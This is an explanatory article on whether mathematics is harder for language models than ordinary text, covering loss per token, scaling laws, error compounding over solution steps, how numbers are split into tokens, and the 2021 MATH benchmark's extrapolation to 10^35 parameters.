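# Is mathematics much harder for language models than ordinary text, and what does large-scale training imply for reasoning?

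## What does it mean for mathematics to be harder for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. For several years mathematics was their best-known weakness. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that making models larger was solving most text tasks but hardly improving their performance on high-school competition problems. Five years later, language models were settling conjectures that had been open for decades. Whether mathematics was ever much harder for these systems than ordinary text depends on what "harder" means, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

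The question mattered because people took mathematics as a test of whether prediction, at a big enough scale, yields reasoning or only a fluent imitation of it. Prose is weak evidence on this point because a passage can sound right without being right, and a calculation is easier to check. In *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, August 2026), a mathematician recalled assuming, when ChatGPT was new, that such models could retrieve what was already in documents but could not do original mathematics. The mathematician admits that this assumption "has not aged well".

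### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. To write either a poem or a proof, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, has about 175 billion of them. Developers set the parameters by training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts the next token at each position of an enormous text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next a little more probable.

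Loss measures how well a model predicts a text. The surprise at a single token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a letter opens with the two tokens "Thank you", and a model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.02 and then "you" a probability of 0.90. The surprises are 3.91 and 0.11 nats, and the loss is their average, 2.01 nats per token. A loss of zero would mean that the model had given every token a probability of 1. No model can do that on real text, because a letter, for example, can open with many different words. Researchers call the part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability the irreducible loss.

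In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 nats per token on the company's own code. OpenAI's newest models have a loss below 0.8. This means the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 45%.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 grade-school problems with written solutions, using the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining. The loss weights all tokens equally, so giving a low probability to the correct digit in the last line adds no more to it than giving the same probability to "thus"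 where "so" would also have worked.

Loss is also measured on an easier task than solving a problem. During training, the model predicts each step from the correct steps before it. When it solves a problem, it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) gives this as the reason errors can build up over a long solution.

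### Three meanings of "harder"

Mathematics might be harder **to predict**, meaning that a model has a higher loss per token on mathematical text than on ordinary text. This comparison can mislead because different tokenizers and data sets give different scores, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (November 2026). Suppose a model's total loss on a line of algebra is 6 nats. If the tokenizer splits the line into three tokens, the loss is 2 nats per token. If it splits every number into single digits and produces six tokens, the same total loss comes to 1 nat per token.

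Mathematics might be harder **to get right**. Researchers measure this by the percentage of whole problems a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. For MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, a program compares the final answer in the model's output with the reference answer, allowing for harmless differences such as 0.5 in place of 1/2. A solution with a sound method but a wrong final answer gets no credit. Researchers have often scored translations with a measure called BLEU, which gives partial credit for runs of words shared with a human translation. Some of the gap between mathematics and other text tasks may therefore come from how they are scored.

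Mathematics might also be harder **to improve by scale**, so that a bigger model brings a smaller gain than it does elsewhere. For loss, researchers express such gains as a scaling law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used the form

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the number of parameters (or the amount of computing power or data), L∞ is the irreducible loss, x₀ is a fitted constant and α sets the speed of improvement. For ordinary language their table gives α = 0.070 for parameters, with no separate irreducible term because they could not yet estimate one. Ten times the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.070, or 0.85. Gains from scale can just as well be gains in accuracy, counted in percentage points on a benchmark for each tenfold increase in size. The 2021 warning about MATH concerned accuracy, and a slow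 rise in accuracy does not by itself imply a slow fall in loss.

A model's loss can get worse while its accuracy improves. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for up to 100 passes through the same problems, its loss on unseen problems soon began to worsen, but the share of those problems it solved on a single attempt kept rising for almost the whole run. Accuracy can also improve while loss stays the same. Pachocki says in the OpenAI post that chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss.

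### One wrong token

Consider the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, and this solution:

> Expand the bracket: 3x − 12 = 2x + 5. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 12 = 5. Add 12 to both sides: x = 17.

If every word, number, letter and sign counts as one token, the solution has 37 tokens, and the preceding text nearly determines most of them. For example, "sides" follows "Subtract 2x from both", and 2x + 5 is copied from the question. Much of the risk of error is at the first 12, where a common mistake is to leave the 4 unmultiplied and write 3x − 4.

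Suppose a model gives each of the other 36 tokens a probability of 0.99, but at that one position gives "12" a probability of 0.40 and "4" a probability of 0.60. Its loss on the whole solution is only 0.035 nats per token. But if it always writes its most probable token, it will write 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and get x = 9, which is wrong. If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would fall by only about a hundredth of a nat per token, to 0.024, and the model would get the right answer.

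Solutions written by real models are lopsided in much the same way. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, write more than a million tokens in answer to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. At each position they computed the entropy, the average surprise expected under the model's own probabilities. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half the positions, which means a single token had more than 99.8% of the probability. Only a fifth of the positions were above 0.672 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. The tokens there were mostly words that set the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "since" and "suppose". Pieces of formulas were among the most predictable tokens.

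But low entropy doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can be nearly certain of a wrong digit. To find the damaging tokens directly, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, let the model continue 64 times from each position in a solution and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. A "cliff token" is one at which this share drops sharply, by more than sampling noise would explain. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer is 25. The model wrote a 7 where a 3 belonged and finished with 22.

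Ko and colleagues then took failed solutions and restarted them at the first cliff token. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when they deleted the token and 23% of the time when they left it in. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of these tokens were the ones the model had rated most probable, so bad luck in sampling does not explain all of them.

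A wrong digit usually makes the result of a calculation wrong, whereas a poorly chosen word usually leaves ordinary prose understandable. If a model writes "big" where "heavy" would have been better, readers of a storm report will still understand what happened. Small errors can matter outside mathematics too. A missing "not" can change what a contract requires, and one wrong bracket can make a computer program fail. People also make such errors. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who had to calculate by hand and got 18 right. Both wrong answers were due to small arithmetic errors.

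### From steps to answers

The longer a solution is, the more likely a model is to make a mistake somewhere in it. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Then the answer is right with probability p^20. At p = 0.95, the model would look very competent on any single step but would get the answer right only about 36% of the time.

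| Chance that each step is right | 8 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 66% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 92% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

The longest grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected take eight steps, so a model that gets nine steps in ten right would still fail on more than half of them. The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which success falls to a rate s after ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. When errors are already rare, making them ten times rarer lets a model take about ten times as many steps before its success rate falls to s. A gain in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on short questions but adds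 hundreds of steps on long ones.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. It assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, which is not true of real problems. A model that never errs on half of its problems and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half would have an average step accuracy of 95%. It would get 56% of the 20-step answers right, rather than the 36% given by the formula, because all its errors are in half of the problems. Dependence between steps can also lower accuracy. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a model became more likely to err once its own earlier errors were in the text before it, though models trained to write long chains of thought did not show this effect.

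The formula also ignores the possibility that a model will correct its own errors. Of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. In one of them, the estimated chance of success fell to 16%, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic. The 2021 claim by Cobbe and colleagues that models of this type "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" was therefore too strong as a statement about what such models can ever do.

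Estimates of how often long solutions fail also depend on what counts as a step. In a well-known pessimistic argument, every token is a step. If each token has a 1% chance of being fatally wrong, a 300-token solution succeeds about 5% of the time, and longer ones have almost no chance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors concentrate at a small number of key tokens, and that this number grows more slowly than the text does. If ten key tokens each carry a 5% risk and the other 290 each carry a 0.01% risk, the solution succeeds 58% of the time, and adding another 300 routine tokens lowers that only to 56%. This is a good objection to counting tokens, but it doesn't help when longer solutions also involve many more key decisions, as in long multiplication, where every digit matters.

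The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge from accuracy whether scale is helping. Suppose that larger models raise p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.8. Their scores on 20-step problems would be 0.0001%, 0.08% and 1.2%, so a benchmark would show almost no progress. Raising p to 0.9 would increase the score to 12%, and raising it to 0.99 would increase it to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), whose work is covered in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), similarly argued that scores requiring an exact match can jump suddenly while the underlying loss improves smoothly. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that larger models are getting no better at the individual steps, nor is it good evidence that a jump is coming, since p might stall at 0.8.

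## Is mathematical text harder to predict than ordinary text?

Mathematical text is mostly not harder to predict than ordinary text. In 2020, a year before MATH appeared, researchers at OpenAI published the first direct comparison of loss on the two, and loss was much lower on mathematics. Later measurements on papers by mathematicians also found a lower loss, though by a smaller margin. Loss can show gains on single steps that accuracy misses, but models with a low average loss on mathematics could still get most competition problems wrong.

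### The 2020 comparison

Henighan and colleagues tested whether scaling laws hold outside ordinary text. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on images, video and mathematics, and took the figures for language from GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. Their mathematics came from a program that generates school-style problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus, probability and a few other areas. The models read these problems one character at a time, and the researchers counted the loss only on the answers.

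They fitted the scaling law from the previous section to both kinds of text. With N for the number of parameters, and the fraction turned over so that the exponent is negative, the fits are:

- ordinary language: L(N) = (N / 1.47×10¹⁴)^−0.070
- generated mathematics: L(N) = 0.28 + (N / 1.1×10⁴)^−0.16

For a model with a billion parameters (N = 10⁹), (N / 1.47×10¹⁴)^(−0.070) gives a language loss of 2.30 nats per token. For mathematics, (N / 1.1×10⁴)^(−0.16) gives 0.16, and adding the irreducible loss of 0.28 brings the total to 0.44.

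| Parameters | Language loss | Mathematics loss | Mathematics loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.70 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 10 billion | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Ten times the parameters cuts the reducible mathematics loss, the part above the floor, by about 31%, against about 15% for the language loss. The total mathematics loss falls by only 11% between one and ten billion parameters, so whether mathematics improved faster than language depends on how seriously one takes the floor. (The ten-billion row for mathematics also goes beyond any model the researchers trained.)

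There are good reasons not to take it very seriously. The answer to a well-posed problem follows from the question, so a perfect solver would have zero loss. Henighan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of the answers "should truly vanish". All of the 0.44 nats is therefore avoidable in principle, whereas some unknown part of the 2.30 nats for language is not. The floor of 0.28 comes from test problems harder than those in training, on which the team expected some loss to remain however well a model learned the training problems. When they fitted the loss against computing power instead of parameters, the floor was 0.14.

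A loss of 0.44 nats per character corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the right character, which isn't especially good for text with only one right continuation. If the loss were the same at every character, a model would give a correct five-character answer a probability of only 11%.

The missing floor for language also distorts the comparison of speeds, because the percentage drop is measured against the whole loss for language but only the reducible part for mathematics. If 1.2 of the 2.30 nats of language loss were irreducible, the same drop of 0.34 nats would be 31% of the reducible loss, the same rate as for mathematics.

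The units also differ, since a token of ordinary text covers several characters. Bits per character is a fairer measure because it divides the total surprise by the length of the text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of training text, reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 0.29 tokens per byte. GPT-3 kept that tokenizer, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. One nat is 1.44 bits, so at that rate 2.30 nats per token is about 0.97 bits per character, compared with 0.64 for the generated mathematics. This reduces the gap from a factor of five to a factor of about 1.5. The gap would be even smaller for plain English prose, which has longer tokens than the collection as a whole.

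Finally, the problems were machine-generated, and the mathematics models trained on nothing else. The program that generates them has a difficulty setting s, with roughly 10^s different problems at each setting. Training drew equally from settings 3 to 10, so the models saw the thousand or so easiest problems repeatedly and may have memorised them. The researchers also left two types of probability problem out of the fits. On those, larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones, but higher accuracy. The experiment does show that loss on problems with exact answers can fall smoothly with scale.

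The same work also found that the best network shape differs between mathematics and language. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and its width is the number of values it uses to represent a token in each layer. For a fixed number of parameters, mathematics models did best when the width was about 5 times the number of layers, while for language the best ratio was about 100. One of the mathematics models had 128 layers and a width of 1,024. Image models also did best at a ratio of about 5, even though predicting pixels is not much like algebra, so the mathematics result may not be due to calculation needing many steps in sequence.

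Henighan and colleagues also tested extrapolation, meaning performance on problems harder than those in training. The training problems went up to difficulty 10 and the test problems up to 19. Loss rose smoothly above level 10, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems. On this evidence, size improves extrapolation only by lowering training loss.

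### Mathematics written by people

Generated problems can also look very hard to predict. In *The Pile*, the largest GPT-3 model has a loss of 0.71 bits per byte on web pages, 0.77 on scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv, and 2.02 on problems from the same generator that Henighan's team used, the highest of all 22 parts of the collection. The main difference from that team's measurement is that this one includes the questions. Even the best model has an average loss of 3.3 bits on a random digit, because all ten digits are equally likely. A question such as "What is 4817 + 2093?" consists largely of random digits, so its high loss has nothing to do with reasoning.

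Training data can even reverse whether scientific papers or web pages are harder to predict. The same work compares models that share a 1.3-billion-parameter architecture and were trained on equal amounts of different text. A model trained on filtered web pages had a loss of 1.09 on web text and 1.82 on scientific papers. One trained on the mixed collection, which contains papers, had a loss of 1.00 on web text and 0.79 on papers.

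Huang, Zhang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison for mathematics proper in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured bits per character on about 100 million characters of mathematics papers and a similar amount of web text, all from September and October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. All 19 general-purpose base models predicted the papers better than the web text, with 0.39 to 0.54 bits per character for papers and 0.53 to 0.65 for web pages. Four of the model families include two models that differ roughly tenfold in size, which allows a direct check on the effect of scale.

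| Family | Parameters | Web text, bits per character | Mathematics papers, bits per character | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7 to 65 billion | 0.629 to 0.557 (−11%) | 0.510 to 0.441 (−14%) | 3.0% to 10.0% |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 0.612 to 0.527 (−14%) | 0.500 to 0.429 (−14%) | 3.5% to 12.4% |
| DeepSeek | 7 to 67 billion | 0.635 to 0.568 (−11%) | 0.500 to 0.430 (−14%) | 4.5% to 16.6% |
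| Qwen | 7 to 72 billion | 0.645 to 0.557 (−14%) | 0.483 to 0.415 (−14%) | 13.4% to 36.2% |

Scale reduced the loss on mathematics papers at least as fast as the loss on web text in every family. Yet the largest Llama 2 model, which predicted mathematics papers much better than web pages, still failed on seven MATH problems out of eight. (The Qwen scores may be too high, because Huang and colleagues found signs that those models had seen MATH problems in pretraining.)

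A model can predict mathematical text well and still fail to solve problems. Much of a mathematics paper is prose with stock phrases, and authors keep using the same symbol for an object once they have named it. When its loss is measured, the model is also given the correct earlier steps. An unexpected substitution with a loss of 10 nats adds only 0.01 nats per token to the average loss on a 1,000-token proof, but a model that has to find the proof must come up with the substitution itself.

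Models with lower loss on mathematical text still tend to be better at solving mathematics problems. Across the models in the study, excluding Qwen, bits per character on the papers had a correlation of −0.95 with the average score on four mathematics benchmarks. The correlation with loss on web text was much weaker. DeepSeek's specialised mathematics model, with 7 billion parameters, had a slightly lower loss on the papers than the company's general model with 67 billion, 0.420 against 0.430. The smaller model scored 28.0% on MATH, and the larger one scored 16.6%.

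That last pair also shows the limits of the correlation. The two models differed by 0.01 bits per character in loss but by 11 percentage points in score. Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model with almost the same loss as DeepSeek's specialised model, scored only 16.6%. The right kind of training data seems to have improved problem solving more than you would expect from the loss on papers. The study covers base models from 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI's more recent published loss figures are for code.

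Surprise can also reflect writing habits that have no bearing on difficulty. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) trained a simple language model on mathlib, a large human-written library of proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The model's surprise was then measured on other proofs. It was 5.15 bits per token on unseen text from mathlib and 7.00 on a library of OpenAI's AI-generated proofs. The higher figure need not mean that the AI's mathematics was stranger or deeper, because two proofs can take the same steps under different names. The author concludes that the measure mostly captures naming. Surprise on human research code outside mathlib was 6.67 bits per token, close to the figure for the AI-generated proofs.

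One set of results does suggest that technical subjects gain less from scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each, which is small by commercial standards. They then measured loss on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. To compare subject groups they used the ratio of two losses:

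G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here F is the computing power used in training, γ sets the initial gap between the groups, and Δβ is the difference between their rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the group in the numerator is catching up.

Science and mathematics questions had the lowest loss when computing power was lowest, and the other subjects caught up as it increased. With one of the three training sets, a hundredfold increase in computing power cut the loss on science and mathematics from 2.45 to 1.56, or 36%, and the loss on the humanities from 3.16 to about 1.61, or 49%. With another training set, which is rich in academic and legal documents, the loss on the humanities was 29% higher than on science and mathematics at first but ended within 5% of it. This is only weak evidence about mathematics, because the science and mathematics group also includes subjects such as biology and the questions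 are multiple-choice. Still, it is evidence against the idea that small models start out worse at technical material.

The rate of improvement also depends on the training mixture, not only on the kind of text being predicted. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models with different training mixtures on HumanEval, a test of programming. A single exponent for the effect of more data explained only 17% of the variation in their results. Loss on the test fell more slowly with data when the mixture lacked code, as expected, and also when it lacked mathematics. An exponent from one experiment, including the 0.16 from 2020, is therefore specific to that experiment's combination of training text and test.

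### The tokens that decide a solution

When an answer is a single token, researchers can directly measure the probability a model gives it. Henighan and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family the question "What is 6 times 4?" and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones moved probability towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with high probability. An accuracy score would have missed the shift towards multiples, because the models at that stage were still wrong.

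It is less obvious which tokens matter in a long solution. As the previous section described, a model writes most of a solution with near certainty and is uncertain at about a fifth of the positions. Wang and colleagues tested whether those uncertain positions matter by changing the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to pick its top choice, and doing so only at the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy on AIME problems much more than doing so only at the other tokens. Raising the temperature at the uncertain tokens improved accuracy somewhat, while raising it at the others could make the output nonsensical.

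Wang and colleagues then studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts the answer. This training normally adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens in an attempt, but they adjusted only the 20% about which the model was most uncertain. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME after this training, compared with 45.6% after training on all tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 42.9% compared with 38.1%, and with 8 billion there was hardly any difference. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

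Most of these uncertain positions were already there after pretraining. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after reinforcement learning on all tokens. However, almost all the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the researchers found their one test on a Llama model less convincing because the model's accuracy was so low.

A model can be confident in a token that leads it to a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues located "cliff tokens", at which the chance of a right answer suddenly drops, and checked the probability the model had given each one. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of these tokens had a probability above 99%. These confident mistakes, as opposed to unlucky draws, made up a larger share of cliff tokens in larger models of the same family. The share rose from 30% to 48% between the smallest and largest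 Qwen models, and from 9% to 22% between the Llama models.

Mistakes that a model makes with near certainty are also harder to correct. When Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid single cliff tokens, they got larger gains from uncertain tokens than from near-certain ones. Still, near-certain tokens are so common that any one of them is relatively unlikely to be a cliff. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens other than the model's top prediction made up 5% of the text but 53% of the cliffs.

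### How splitting numbers made arithmetic harder

Some early errors in arithmetic came from the way tokenizers split numbers. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. This works well for words but splits numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for 710 but none for 711, and split four-digit numbers in several different ways. The model therefore had to learn separately how each fragment behaves in a sum. The mathematics models of 2020 avoided this problem because they read single characters.

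For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every number of up to three digits its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080, because that lines up units with units and thousands with thousands. Singh and Strouse found that they could make the tokens follow this right-to-left grouping by writing numbers with commas.

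| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Without commas, the tokens of the sum don't line up with the tokens being added. For example, the first digit of the sum's second token, 315, is the last digit of 830 plus the last digit of 352, plus a carry from 208 + 945.

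On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs or hash marks in the same places worked about as well, so the models' familiarity with commas in large numbers does not seem to explain the gain. Adding separators or spaces without changing the grouping did not help, which suggests that the gain did not come from extra tokens giving the models more room to compute.

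The errors fit this explanation closely. When the sum had the same number of digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 was right about 94% of the time even without commas. When the sum was longer than both, accuracy fell to 8%. In nearly all of these failures, the model got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, just after the first token boundary. Carries make addition harder for people, but the number of carries had no clear effect on the model's accuracy.

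Singh and Strouse also found a remedy that needs no new tokenizer. When their examples led the model to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the original problem had commas. The bad grouping also reduced accuracy in larger models, but by less.

Developers have not settled on one way to split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for up to three digits. Controlled experiments have favoured single digits for arithmetic, but these require more tokens. *IGC* (2025) explains that Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so the model can't identify which token holds the thousands without first determining the length of the whole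 number. A survey, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), calls number splitting "a persistent bottleneck".

The way models split numbers into tokens was never the main obstacle in competition mathematics. Llama 1 and Llama 2 split numbers into single digits, yet their largest versions solved only 10% and 12% of the MATH problems.

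## Why did researchers conclude in 2021 that scaling would not solve competition mathematics?

In 2021, making a language model 15 times larger raised its score on the MATH benchmark by only 1.5 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues extended that trend and concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of the problems. Their arithmetic was correct, and they were right that increasing size alone was hopeless. But they based the trend on four small models that got nearly every problem wrong, and they assumed that nothing except size would change.

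### The benchmark

MATH contains 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, all with full written solutions. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, and AIME problems are level 5.

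In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles in one way and two marbles of different colours in six ways, so the answer is 7. The calculation is easy once you see how to split the problem into cases. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test that kind of insight, because large transformers could already do most routine calculations.

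For a rough comparison with people, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 of the problems, with an hour to work and no calculator. The lowest score was 8 (40%), from a student who disliked mathematics. Three others got 13, 14 and 15, and the two with strong competition records got 18 each. Four of the six had co-written the paper, so the sample was hardly representative.

### From 6.9% to 10³⁵ parameters

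No model came close to that. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, and got these results:

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | extra mathematics pretraining, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | same | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | same | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | same | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
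| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

They also tried BART, a transformer with a different design, which scored 4.9%.

The extrapolation is easy to reconstruct from the GPT-2 rows. It assumes a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

- Accuracy rose by 6.9 − 5.4 = 1.5 points.
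- A 15-fold increase is log₁₀ 15 = 1.176 tenfold steps, so each step added 1.5 / 1.176 = 1.28 points.
- Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or 33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 steps.
- Multiplying 1.5 billion parameters by 10²⁶ gives about 10³⁵.

That is about 6 × 10²³ times the size of GPT-3, or roughly one GPT-3 for every atom in 12 grams of carbon.

The researchers' conclusion was conditional, though people often remember it as a claim that language models could never do mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "assuming a log-linear scaling trend, models would need around 10³⁵ parameters", and that if trends continued, "simply using bigger versions of today's Transformers will not solve our task". They concluded that "we will need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

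The result stood out because scaling seemed to work almost everywhere else. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning in words, performance was improving fast enough with model size to reach human level fairly soon. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a few more orders of magnitude of scale would solve HumanEval, the programming test.

### Four points near the floor

The extrapolation covers 26 tenfold increases in parameter count, based on data that span little more than one. Sampling error alone makes the result very uncertain. With 5,000 test problems, a 95% interval for the 1.5-point rise runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, assuming the two scores are independent. The top of that range would put 40% accuracy at about 10²⁵ parameters, and the bottom at about 10⁷⁹. The range is probably somewhat narrower because the models answered the same problems. The two GPT-3 models with examples in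 their prompts improved faster, by about 1.9 points per tenfold increase, which would put 40% accuracy at about 10²⁹ parameters.

The gain was also uneven across subjects. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2 model, accuracy fell slightly in number theory and intermediate algebra. The smallest model did better at precalculus (7.3%) than at prealgebra (5.2%), although people generally find precalculus harder.

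Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), 24.4% of the answers in MATH's training set are whole numbers from −10 to 10. Guessing randomly among those 21 numbers would get 4.8% of those problems right, or about 1.2% of the whole set. A model that had learned which answers are most common would do better. Guessing can't explain all the correct answers, because the largest GPT-2 model got around 15% of the easiest problems right and only around 4% of the hardest. But if even a fifth of a 5% score comes from lucky guesses, the score is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

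Researchers who forecast benchmark scores now try to avoid using results this close to chance. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas for accuracy on 12 benchmarks, leaving out models that scored less than five points above chance because such results are noisy. The GPT-2 scores would barely meet that threshold even if chance were zero.

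Scoring rules also matter when differences are this small. *Skywork-Math* (2024) found that using different programs to extract and match answers could change a MATH score by up to 5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues scored all their models the same way, so scoring differences don't explain the rise they saw, but they make small gaps between separate studies hard to interpret.

When scores are near zero, the rate at which they rise with model size is also a poor guide to the rate at higher scores. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives MATH scores of 24.2%, 43.3% and 50.0% for base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. That is about 31 points per tenfold increase in parameters, 24 times the 2021 rate. These models were trained very differently from GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain the faster rise, but the Gemma scores still show substantial improvement with size.

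### Writing out the steps made things worse

Writing out a solution before answering, as people usually do with competition problems, made the largest GPT-2 model less accurate. Its accuracy was 6.9% when Hendrycks and colleagues used their default prompt, which asked for the final answer at once, and 5.3% when it wrote a full solution first. The loss was about as large as the whole gain from making the model 15 times bigger.

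The written solutions had correct notation and usually stayed on topic, but many of the steps made no sense. One problem was to find the largest volume you can get by rotating a right triangle with legs of 8 and 15 centimetres about one of its legs. The model wrote that 120/7 equals 120π and gave that as its answer. The right answer is 600π. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake leads to more mistakes in the text that follows.

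They then gave the 0.7-billion-parameter model part of the correct solution as a hint. Even when it was given everything except the final answer, it was right only about 40% of the time, although in many of these solutions the answer follows immediately from the last line. A model that often fails to get the answer from a correct solution is unlikely to benefit from writing out its own faulty steps.

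These experiments seemed to rule out the most natural way around the problem of size, but they involved only models with 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-3 models could not write out solutions, because their output was limited to 20 tokens and the examples in their prompts showed only answers. Written solutions also seemed to have some value in training, since the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy dropped to 6.3% when it trained on answers alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that models might make better use of written steps once their output became more reliable.

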